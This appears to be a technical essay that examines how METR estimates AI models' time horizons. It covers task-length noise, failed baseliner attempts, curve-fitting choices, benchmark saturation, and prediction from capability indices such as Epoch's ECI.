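Correcting for noise cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. When METR used only its private tasks, the correction cut the horizon by 26%, from 7 hours 11 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. Overall, METR judges that accounting for noise could lower the model's 50% horizon by 25 to 40% with its standard curve. The model's 80% horizon rose by about 9%.

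These numbers are very uncertain. A 36% reduction implies that doubling the noise raises the horizon by 57% on average, but METR's simulations of doubled noise ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. The method also extrapolates from data with extra noise to data with none, where it can't be checked. METR says it can't rule out a true reduction anywhere between 0 and 60%. The size of the reduction also depends on the curve fitted to the data. A curve with the same steepness for every model gave a horizon that was lower to begin with and much less sensitive to noise. The correction reduced it by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, which is close to the standard curve's corrected figure.

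Even so, there is good reason to think the sign is right. The made-up suite shows how horizons are pushed up near the top of any suite with few long tasks, and the same thing happens on average in the simulations. Cotra, who works at METR, cited guessed human times as one of her reasons for not taking the 12-hour figure literally.

### Failed attempts push the other way

METR ignores failed attempts when it sets a task's length. This underestimates how long a typical baseliner would take, because slower or less suitable people are often left out of the average. The early-2026 essay argues that METR's lengths reflect the baseliners who were best at each task, and that the others would have needed longer if they had kept going.

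Suppose one person finishes a task in 2 hours, another finishes it in 8, and a third gives up after 10. METR's rule takes the geometric mean of the successful times, 2 and 8, which is 4 hours. We could instead treat the third attempt as showing that this person needed more than 10 hours. If times follow METR's noise model, the geometric mean and the median estimate the same quantity, and the median of 2, 8 and "more than 10" is 8 hours, twice the first estimate.

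Statisticians call this approach survival analysis because medical researchers use it for patients who are still alive when a study ends. In a note for METR, Kwa accepts that it would increase the estimated task lengths, but says METR left out failed attempts because baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length.

This objection has some force. If a person fails because of a bad instruction or a broken environment, counting the attempt as "more than 10 hours" wrongly raises the estimate of the task's length. If people stop out of boredom, the method works well as long as those near the end are as likely to quit as those who aren't. But people who are stuck are probably more likely to quit. They would have needed longer than the method assumes, so in that case it would correct too little.

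In the reanalysis of 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler estimated that accounting for failed attempts raised model horizons by 28 to 47%, or roughly a third to a half of a doubling. An effect of that size is not surprising, since about half of all attempts at longer tasks fail.

Leaving out failures makes horizons too short, while noise in the task lengths makes the highest horizons too long. Multiplying the two corrections for a model like Claude Opus 4.6 gives a result between 23% below and 10% above the published figure. This calculation is crude because the two analyses used different methods, and adding the failures would also change how much noise the lengths contain. But it suggests that applying only one correction may give a less accurate horizon than applying neither.

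### Errors that grow with task length

Independent errors in task lengths have little effect on the trend. Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task's length by a random factor drawn from their baseliners' times, with minimal impact on their results. In a reanalysis, ErnestScribbler also found stable doubling times, and allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals for horizons by only 14%.

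A shared error, such as baseliners all being too fast or all too slow, matters more for each model's horizon. METR's spread of 0.78 implies a possible shift by a factor of 2.2, close to ErnestScribbler's 2.3. If the error is the same for short and long tasks, it shifts all the horizons by the same factor and does not change the doubling time.

An error in human task times could alter the doubling time only if it changes with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that harder tasks may have gone to stronger baseliners, which could cause such an error. The public data aren't enough to test this, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check it. The suggestion is plausible, since Rein said that METR needs more specialised people for longer tasks.

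If average engineers did the short tasks and unusually fast engineers did the long ones, the time labels on the long tasks would be too short relative to the others. Recent models' horizons depend on the long tasks, so these models would look weaker than they are, and real progress would be faster than the measured trend.

Kwa's note for METR credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so researchers estimate how long they take people. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

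Kwa responds that task lengths in the suite span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with length would hardly change the doubling time. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings. If the lengths of the longest tasks were wrong by a factor of 2.3 and those of the shortest were right, the error would be 1.2 doublings out of 13, or 9%.

That works for the whole trend but less well for the recent part, which forecasters tend to rely on. Horizons rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. This is 7.5 doublings, and the same error would be 16% of that number.

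The effect can also be much larger, as METR found when it applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software fixes from open-source projects, with lengths estimated by annotators. Horizons on those tasks doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models released in 2024. METR found that the annotators had underestimated how long its contractors took on the easiest fixes. Weaker models therefore got horizons that were too short, which made horizons appear to grow faster. Kwa and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the difference, but don't claim that it explains all of it.

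### Comparing models with people's success rates

The early-2026 essay argues that a 50% success rate is an odd standard for human-level ability, because METR's own baseliners don't meet it on long tasks. The essay puts their success rate at about 3% for one-month tasks. That figure appears to assume a calendar month of 720 hours. With METR's work month of 167 hours, the same curve gives about 7%.

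The essay therefore proposes a different horizon, the longest task at which the model is still more reliable than the baseliners. METR fits the same kind of curve to people and to models. The log-odds of success at length $t$ are $a - b\log_2 t$, where $a$ measures performance on very short tasks and $b$ how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Writing $m$ for the model and $h$ for humans, the two curves cross where

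$$\log_2 t = \frac{a_m - a_h}{b_m - b_h}.$$

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2.3 hours, but it was more reliable than the human baseliners on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. The baseliners did better on longer tasks because their success rate falls more slowly with task length. The length at which a model and the baseliners are equally reliable, the human-relative horizon, doubled every 1.9 months across all the models in the essay, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

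The point where a model's curve crosses people's is an unstable measure when the two curves are about equally steep, because the calculation divides by the difference between their slopes, which is then close to zero. The human slope is 0.38 and Claude Opus 4.5's is 0.40, and their curves cross at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released a little earlier, the crossing is at 440 minutes. The essay warns against reading too much into the larger figure.

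According to the essay, METR gives little weight to its human success rates because the baseliners had poor incentives to complete long tasks. The essay tests how much this matters by assuming that well-motivated people would succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. Claude Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon then drops from 444 billion minutes to 36.

The essay uses a super-exponential trend to project when models will beat people at every task length. This date moves much less, from September 2026 to December 2026, or to April 2027 if the human success rate at 16 hours is 80%. The author takes this as a sign that the dates are fairly robust. However, they come from a three-parameter curve fitted to a small number of models, and the author acknowledges that the statistical support for the curve depends heavily on which models are included.

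METR's objection seems right to me for the long tasks, which determine where the curves cross. The low success rates recorded on those tasks don't separate people who couldn't do the task from people who stopped trying. The essay's proposal also keeps METR's task lengths, including the long ones that nobody has timed, so it has the same errors in those lengths. But the essay has a point about the standard. Milestone forecasts usually assume that a skilled person can reliably do a month's work in a month, and METR has no data showing how often people manage that on tasks like its own.

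## Fitting a success curve near the top of the task suite

Once METR has a length for every task, it can fit a curve to a model's pass rates. If the model's horizon lies in the middle of the suite's range, most sensible curves give about the same estimate. By early 2026 the best models had nearly saturated TH1.1, and their estimated horizons depended a good deal on which curve METR fitted.

### The logistic model

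METR assumes that a model's chance of passing a task depends on the task's length $t$ and on two numbers, $h$ and $\beta$, which it estimates for each model:

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. At $t = h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

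The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

With a slope of 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds. With a slope of 0.59, each doubling removes only about a third of them. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate $q$:

$$\mathrm{th}_q = h\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

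The expression in brackets is 1/4 for the 80% horizon, which is therefore far below the 50% horizon when the slope is flat and close to it when the slope is steep.

METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most probable. In practice it maximises the weighted log-likelihood

$$\ell = \sum_i w_i\big(S_i \log p_i + (1-S_i)\log(1-p_i)\big),$$

where $S_i$ is the share of runs that the model passed at task $i$ and $p_i$ is the curve's prediction for that task. The weights $w_i$ deal with near-duplicates. The suite's tasks come in about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks, and METR gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. It fits each model separately.

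METR computes the confidence interval with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new test suite by resampling the existing one. METR picks task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then resamples the tasks inside each family and the attempts at each task in the same way, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the fitted horizons as the interval.

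This interval covers the uncertainty from which tasks are in the suite. It doesn't cover errors in the task lengths or the type of curve, because every resample uses the same ones. It also doesn't account for the lack of longer tasks, because no resample can contain a 100-hour task if the suite has none. Running each task more times doesn't narrow the interval much. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases an AI model either passed all its runs at a task or failed all of them, whereas the standard statistical model, which treats runs as independent, would predict about 60%. The number of tasks therefore limits the precision more than the number of runs does.

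### Claude Opus 4.6 beyond 30 hours

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest 50% horizon on TH1.1 when METR examined its own method in March 2026. Its 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of a little over 10. Those two numbers determine the slope:

$$\beta = \frac{\log 4}{\log(719/70)} \approx 0.59$$

(The slopes in the previous section were per doubling of task length. In those units, this one is 0.41, close to Claude Opus 4.5's 0.40.)

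With this slope, the curve gives the model a 37% chance at a 30-hour task, 17% at a work month and about 5% at a work year. The 30-hour figure is at the edge of the data. TH1.1 has no tasks at the other two lengths, so those figures come entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

A slope of 0.59 is low by earlier standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 56 and 15 minutes imply a slope of about 1.05. Perhaps newer models lose reliability more gradually as tasks get longer. But the fitting method would also produce a low slope for a strong model that sometimes makes silly mistakes.

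### Why the shortest tasks move the 50% horizon

A failure lowers the log-likelihood more when the curve predicted a higher chance of success. A curve with a 9-hour horizon and a slope of 1 predicts a 99.8% chance of success on a one-minute task, so a failure there lowers the log-likelihood by 6.3 units. A failure on a 9-hour task, where the predicted chance is 50%, lowers it by 0.7. One careless mistake on a one-minute task therefore affects the fit's log-likelihood as much as nine failures on 9-hour tasks.

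A flatter curve reduces the penalty for failing an easy task. With a slope of 0.59 and a 12-hour horizon, the predicted success rate on a one-minute task is 98%, and a failure adds 3.9 to the log loss. Language models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, so the best fit shifts towards a flatter curve.

METR measured the effect by changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. These two horizons imply a slope of about 1 for the fitted curve.

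The flatter and steeper curves both give a 60% chance of success on tasks of about six hours. The flatter curve is lower for shorter tasks and higher for longer ones, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. In effect, the curve pivots around the middle of the data, so lowering one end raises the other.

A model with a one-hour horizon fails many of the suite's longer tasks, and these failures constrain the fitted curve at long task lengths. Claude Opus 4.6 had few such failures. When METR counted the short tasks as passed, Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon dropped substantially.

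Tasks far from the crossing point can also lower a horizon. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, yet its horizon was 59 minutes. The model failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the fitted curve so much that the curve also fell below the model's results on tasks of 30 to 60 minutes.

A change in slope matters even more for other success rates. Claude Opus 4.6's 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds on the flat curve and five and a half minutes on the steeper one. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because it would be much more sensitive to METR's choice of method and to broken tasks. Measuring it would also require many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and to time people on.

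### The regularization error

The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had also flattened every curve. Until then, the program did not maximise $\ell$ alone but

$$C\,\ell - \beta^2, \qquad C = 10.$$

Statisticians call the second term regularization. It penalises steep slopes, which can help prevent extreme fits when there is little data. Here it pulled slopes towards zero, where task length has no effect on success. METR had no good reason to pull them in that direction.

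The flattening shifted horizons by pivoting the curves, as before. The 50% horizons came out too short for weak models, which pass only the shorter tasks, and too long for strong models. Models in between were less affected. The 80% horizons came out too short for nearly all models. METR corrected this by raising $C$ to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

The correction lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, which is small compared with the confidence intervals. But the uncorrected fit underestimated weak models' horizons and overestimated strong models', which made progress look faster. The trends METR computed before the correction, including the 131-day doubling time in its January release, therefore probably overstated the rate of progress slightly.

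### Other curves for the same results

METR uses the logistic curve for convenience and has no theory of why success should follow it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming puzzles, also describes the curve as a convenient form that does not explain how a model's reasoning degrades. The paper also fitted an exponential decay, in which each additional hour of human time multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. Both curves gave much the same ranking of models and similar horizons.

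Agreement of that kind shows little about longer tasks. If Claude Opus 4.6's chance of success halved with every 12 hours of task length, it would be 18% at 30 hours and about 1 in 15,000 at a work month, where the logistic curve gives 17%. Pure exponential decay describes this model poorly, because it would put success on 70-minute tasks at about 93%, while METR's fit puts it at 80%. But it shows how much two curves with the same 50% horizon can differ on longer tasks.

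METR tried about ten alternatives on its own data. One multiplied the logistic prediction by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has some chance of failure. Another used the Cauchy curve, which levels off much more slowly at both ends and so is less affected by failures on easy tasks. Others minimised squared error, which penalises a surprising failure less, or replaced the formula with the average success rate on tasks of similar length.

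For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across these methods and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. The other models generally varied less. Almost all the changes shortened the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%, and lengthened their 80% horizons, by up to 100%. Twelve hours is therefore near the top of the range of reasonable estimates.

A Weibull curve, which medical statisticians use for survival times, makes the most instructive comparison. METR treated failure as "death", so the chance of success is the chance of surviving to the end of the task:

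$$p(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

A Weibull curve with $k = 1$ is exponential decay. For Claude Opus 4.6, the best-fitting $k$ is about 0.5, so the risk of failure per extra hour shrinks as tasks get longer. The Weibull fit gives a 50% horizon of about 11 hours, nearly the same as the logistic fit.

The table extends four of the fits to longer tasks. Each column follows from the 50% and 80% horizons of that fit.

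| Task length | Logistic, METR's standard | Weibull | Logistic, one slope for all models | Logistic, all tasks under 15 min passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 12 h | 11.2 h | 8.4 h | 9 h |
| 1 hour | 81% | 81% | 86% | 90% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 56% | 51% | 53% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 32% | 26% | 23% |
| 167 hours (work month) | 17% | 7% | 8% | 5% |
| 2,000 hours (work year) | 5% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.4% |

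All four curves agree to within 5 percentage points at 8 hours, but they differ by a factor of more than three at a work month and several hundred at a work year. The standard logistic and the Weibull match almost perfectly up to 8 hours, so adding more 8-hour tasks would not distinguish them.

Forecasters mostly use the 50% horizon, where the disagreement is much smaller, a factor of 1.5 or 0.6 doublings. The choice of curve matters more for estimating how often today's models would already succeed at a month-long task. Fitting a curve can't establish whether that rate is one in six or one in twenty.

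### Evidence for one shared slope

METR used cross-validation to see which curve predicts best. It left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and compared the predictions with the AI model's results on the missing family. Leaving out whole families matters because tasks within a family are similar, so fitting a curve to half of a family would give it an unfair advantage in predicting the other half.

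A logistic curve with one slope for all models and only $h$ free to vary did best on both of METR's error measures. METR arrived at it by testing regularization that pulled each slope towards the average instead of towards zero. Predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, until every model had the same slope. The standard logistic and the Weibull did slightly worse and were about level with each other.

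Nguyen and Fithian got a similar result with different tests. They compared a shared-slope curve with METR's original specification in 12 tests, using three task weightings, and the shared slope scored better in 11.

The usual explanation for such a result is that there is too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model, so the extra parameters mostly fit noise. The slope is hardest to estimate for a model near the top of the suite, because only one side of its curve is well measured.

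A shared slope gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. After METR corrected for noise in the task lengths, the standard, shared-slope, Weibull and reliability-ceiling (0.995) fits all gave between 6.8 and 7.9 hours. As a single starting point for early 2026, 8 hours is therefore better supported than the published 12.

The shared slope has its own weakness because it is estimated from models of very different ability. If newer models have flatter curves, it will underestimate their horizons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had to borrow a slope this way for benchmarks that published only one overall score per model, and it warned that the resulting horizons could be badly wrong far from the benchmark's median task length. The leading models' horizons are usually the furthest from that length.

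### A few public tasks

The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of curve. In TH1.1, 34 of the 228 tasks (about 15%) are public, so a model could in principle have seen them in training. METR recalculated every horizon using only the private tasks. The 50% horizon changed by no more than 5 to 10% for most models, but it fell by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of the difference came from the five RE-Bench tasks, which are all public. On one of them, which involves training a small chatbot by reinforcement learning, the success rate rose from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. On three others, it rose from 25% or 50% to between 86% and 100%.

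Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Claude Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The RE-Bench tasks involve optimisation, making a program or a model score as high as possible, and Claude Opus 4.6 does well on such problems generally. METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

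For a forecaster, it is more worrying if the model is simply good at optimisation than if it cheated. If it had cheated, removing the public tasks would fix the problem. If it is good at optimisation, both figures are legitimate, and the right one depends on how common optimisation tasks are among the long tasks that matter. The suite's designers settled that question when they included five RE-Bench problems. The two figures are 0.7 doublings apart, slightly more than the spread across all of METR's alternative curves.

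### Saturation in the confidence intervals

METR's confidence intervals show saturation clearly, because the upper bound moves further from the estimate as a model nears the top of the suite. The first four rows of the table come from METR (2026), which announced TH1.1 in January. These rows predate the regularization correction.

| Model | 50% horizon on TH1.1 | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate | Width in doublings |
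|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 h | 0.5 to 1.8 h | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| o3 | 2.0 h | 1.2 to 3.4 h | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 h | 2.0 to 8.0 h | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 h | 2.8 to 12 h | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 5.5 | 3.6 |

The lower end of Claude Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, is below the estimate by a factor of 2.3, which is ordinary. The upper end, 66 hours, is much farther away because some resamples happen to leave out most of the long tasks the model failed. With few of those failures to pull the curve down, it crosses 50% at a length well beyond the data. The model would have been 5 doublings short of a work month at the lower end and 1.3 doublings short at the upper end.

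The same problem is easier to see in methods that use no formula. One of METR's alternatives estimates the success rate at each length from nearby tasks alone, so short tasks can't distort the top of the curve. When METR tested this method on Claude Opus 4.6 by adding noise to the task lengths, the fitted curve sometimes didn't fall below 50% at any length in the suite, so the method gave no 50% horizon. The logistic formula always gives one, even when the suite has no tasks that could confirm it.

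The same problem explains why METR chose 16 hours for its May 2026 notice about unreliable measurements. The longest tasks in TH1.1 are less than twice as long as a 16-hour horizon, which leaves very little room to see the success rate fall for a model with that horizon.

### What TH2 changed

Kinniment and colleagues report a 27-hour horizon for the best public models, which is 2.9 doublings below TH2's longest task of about 200 hours. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was only 1.3 doublings below the longest task in TH1.1. The leading models' 50% crossing is therefore back inside the measured range, with harder tasks beyond it to constrain the fitted curve.

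Very long tasks can in principle also distinguish a flat success curve from a steep one. For a model with a 27-hour horizon, a slope of 0.59 predicts 23% success on 200-hour tasks and a slope of 1 predicts 12%. Detecting that difference with reasonable confidence would take nearly 50 tasks of that length, because repeated runs at the same task mostly have the same outcome, so each task gives roughly one pass or fail. Tasks of 50 or 100 hours would help too, though the two curves are closer together at those lengths. Errors in the long tasks' lengths make the curves even harder to distinguish.

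TH2 will saturate as well. According to METR, TH1.1 became unreliable when horizons passed about half the length of its longest task. Half the length of TH2's longest task is a little over 100 hours, two doublings above the November figure. At the doubling times of 89 and 131 days measured on TH1.1, the best models would reach that level between May and August 2027. If the same rule applies, METR's measurements will become unreliable again before any model reaches a work month, or 167 hours.

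### Whether human time tracks difficulty

Every fit so far assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Their method converts human time into difficulty with a flexible function $f$ and estimates its shape from the data.

In their simpler model, $f$ is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that in this case can only rise. All AIs share one slope. Their fuller model uses item-response theory, which examiners developed to work out pupils' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Each AI $j$ has an ability $\alpha_j$ and each task $i$ a difficulty $\theta_i$, and the log-odds of success are

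$$\alpha_j - \beta\theta_i.$$

The difficulty $\theta_i$ is a function $f$ of the task's log length, plus one random amount for its family and another for the task itself. So two tasks that take people an hour can differ in difficulty, and tasks in the same family tend to be hard or easy together.

The fitted $f$ is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian compared these models with a shared-slope logistic curve by training on four-fifths of the task families at a time and predicting the rest. Both models had lower average error than the logistic curve on all 12 measures.

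Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 period. Some of their horizons moved outside METR's published 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the curves are nearly the same as the shared-slope logistic, so the paper gives no reason to revise recent models' horizons beyond the change a shared slope already makes. It is more relevant to how people interpret the growth between models.

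Under the fuller model, an AI's horizon is the task length whose typical difficulty matches its ability:

$$\log_2 \mathrm{th}_{0.5}(j) = f^{-1}(\alpha_j/\beta)$$

A given gain in ability lengthens the horizon much more where $f$ is flat than where it is steep. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each AI's chance of success at fixed task lengths and found that an AI with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly better at every length than one with a 4-minute horizon. Other horizon increases of the same proportion came with much larger improvements.

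The random spread in difficulty also makes the 80% horizon ambiguous. It could mean the length at which a model has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it passes 80% of all tasks of that length. The second is shorter, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Moss fitted an item-response model to METR's data. For a leading model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, this gave a horizon of about 110 minutes under the first meaning and 5 minutes under the second, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes. A METR researcher replied to Moss that METR's method is closer to the second meaning, since it fits the curve to all the tasks at each length, and was unsure why the 5-minute figure was so low.

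Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities $\alpha_j$ to fit on METR's axis and found that the rescaled values matched METR's published horizons almost exactly ($R^2 = 0.996$), better than their own recalculated horizons did. METR's straight-line assumption is wrong between 2 and 30 minutes, but the fit uses a model's results on every task, so the local error mostly averages out. The published horizons may therefore be more reliable as a measure of general ability at these tasks than as a measure of hours.

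That would reassure someone who wants to compare models or follow a trend. But a milestone threshold is stated in hours, and a forecaster needs $f$ at 167 hours to say which ability corresponds to a 167-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume in advance that $f$ stays straight above 30 hours, the limit of their data. They sketch a hypothetical version that flattens and steepens again beyond one day.

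The flat stretch they found covers a factor of 15 in task length. A stretch of the same size starting at 30 hours would end at 450 hours, well past a work month. If $f$ were flat there, a model that had just mastered 30-hour tasks would need only a little more ability to reach a work-month horizon, so models would get there much sooner than the trend suggests. If $f$ were steep there instead, horizons would stay below a work month for a long time even as models improved. Forecasters who expect later doublings to come more easily are in effect assuming that $f$ is flat in this range.

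TH2's longer tasks let us estimate $f$ between 30 and 200 hours, which was impossible in October. The estimate will be rough at first because we infer a task's difficulty from which models pass it and which fail. If all but one or two models fail a task, it could be slightly or far too hard for the models that failed. METR also made TH2 more open-ended, so the new tasks may be hard in ways the old ones weren't, and a bend in $f$ near 30 hours could come from the change of suite.

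## Placing models above the longest tasks by other evidence

From spring 2026 until TH2 gave METR's scale some headroom in November, the strongest models were beyond what TH1.1 could measure, so evaluators and forecasters used other evidence to place them.

### Reporting a lower bound

The simplest option is to report only a lower bound on the horizon. Suppose a suite has 20 unrelated tasks of about 16 hours and a model passes 15 of them. A model with a horizon of exactly 16 hours would do that well only about 2% of the time, so this model's horizon is almost certainly longer. Passing all 20 would make the bound more certain, but we still couldn't tell a 30-hour horizon from a 3,000-hour one without assuming a curve for how success falls with task length. METR says TH1.1 can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so any higher reading supports only a lower bound.

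The bound also depends on the estimated task lengths. METR thinks it has probably overestimated the lengths of most of its longest tasks. If the tasks labelled 16 hours really take 8, the bound is 8 hours.

A lower bound is useful to a forecaster once it exceeds a milestone, but ruling out a dangerous ability requires an upper bound, which is harder to get. In June, METR (2026) tried to find an upper bound for Claude Mythos 5 by running the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. It also sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on poorly chosen measures of success.

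METR concluded that these tasks couldn't give an upper bound. It called the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but this is weak evidence because a model well above the trend could have produced similar results on such easy tasks. Anthropic also supplied a little information that supported a roughly on-trend advance.

METR judged that Mythos 5 was likely unable to "fully and reliably automate" research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks. Suppose "reliably" means four times in five, and the projects take two working weeks, or 80 hours. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a model with an 80% horizon of 80 hours has a 50% horizon of 320 hours. A model could therefore fall short of METR's standard and still have a 50% horizon of more than a work month.

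### Predicting the horizon from other benchmarks

New models usually come with scores on several public benchmarks. If such scores predicted the horizons of past models, they may predict the next one too. Single benchmarks are poor predictors, so analysts combine many. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) puts models on one scale with an item-response model, the kind of statistics that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks:

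$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch estimates all of these together from a table of scores. The table can have gaps because a model's score on one benchmark helps predict its scores on the others. Epoch has since moved to a Bayesian version, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates, according to Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

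The next step is to fit past models' horizons to the index. Ho and colleagues at Epoch got

$$\text{horizon} = e^{3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

in minutes. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the index's original scale, so the formula gives 218 minutes. METR measured 138 minutes for GPT-5 on TH1 and 214 on TH1.1, so the prediction is either 58% too high or almost exactly right, depending on the suite. On data that Ho and colleagues had held out of the fit, the formula explained 85% of the variation in horizons. The median for single benchmarks was 62%.

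In February 2026 an independent analyst applied this approach to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex before METR had published a horizon for either. The analyst added four newer benchmarks to Epoch's data and refitted the index on ten benchmarks of agentic work or difficult reasoning. The analyst then regressed the logarithm of the horizon on the index for eight models from 2025, giving more weight to the stronger models.

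Only three benchmark scores were available for GPT-5.3-Codex and four for Claude Opus 4.6. The one benchmark they shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, where they scored 65% and 63% respectively. The fit put GPT-5.3-Codex about where the analyst's Twitter followers had guessed and Claude Opus 4.6 far above their guess, largely because of its very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The analyst didn't trust the Opus estimate, suspecting that companies publish the scores that flatter their models, and guessed lower.

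Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many benchmarks, including an exceptional one on ARC-AGI-2. Adding that model to the data lowered the index's difficulty estimate for ARC-AGI-2 and raised it for SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark. GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, although neither model had taken another test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimated time horizon was 11 hours.

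| Model | Followers' average guess | Analyst's guess before Gemini 3.1 Pro | METR's measurement | METR's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 h | 8.7 h | 12.0 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.7 h | 8.25 h | 5.8 h | 3.2 to 14 h |

METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at twice that of GPT-5.3-Codex, so the first fit had the order right and the additional data reversed it. The analyst's guesses were 27% too low for one model and 42% too high for the other. Those guesses were reasonable, since both fall inside METR's intervals, but they are hard to grade because the measurements are so uncertain. The guess for Claude Opus 4.6 is also close to the 8 hours 20 minutes that METR got when it used one slope for all models.

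In April 2026, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview by fitting six kinds of curve to 19 models that had both a METR horizon and a score on a similar index. Mythos Preview scored 186.6 on that index, nearly ten points above Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model METR had measured.

| Curve | Variation explained ($R^2$) | Typical error on a left-out model | Predicted 50% horizon |
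|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 0.978 | 23% | 7.7 h |
| Power law | 0.906 | 17% | 10.1 h |
| Sigmoid | 0.970 | 26% | 11.8 h |
| Linear | 0.946 | 22% | 15.9 h |
| Piecewise linear | 0.972 | 18% | 16.8 h |
| Quadratic | 0.959 | 32% | 27.1 h |

The cubic curve fits best and gives the lowest estimate, which Donahue reasonably attributes to overfitting. His preferred estimate, about 16 hours, uses only the 14 models released since OpenAI's o1. On those models, the linear and quadratic fits agree, and the typical error on a left-out model is 9 to 11%. But this error measures how well the line predicts models that mostly lie between others, and Mythos Preview lay beyond them all. METR couldn't check the estimate closely either, because it doesn't trust TH1.1 measurements beyond 16 hours.

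The index score was also uncertain. Company-reported scores place models about 6 to 11 points away from where third-party scores do. On Donahue's line, the horizon doubles roughly every 11 or 12 points, so an analyst who mixed the two kinds of score could be wrong by half a doubling or more. Anthropic, which calculates its own version of ECI, warned that few benchmarks were hard enough to locate Mythos Preview precisely on the index.

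Single benchmarks are less reliable for estimating time horizons near their ceiling. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software fixes on which METR had found suspiciously fast growth. Donahue's regression converts that score to a horizon of 11.3 hours. Another analyst estimated how long each fix had taken people and got 34.4 hours from the same score, but said the answer could be almost anything because nobody knows the highest score that the benchmark's flaws allow. Ho and colleagues had already found SWE-bench Verified "actively detrimental" for predicting horizons.

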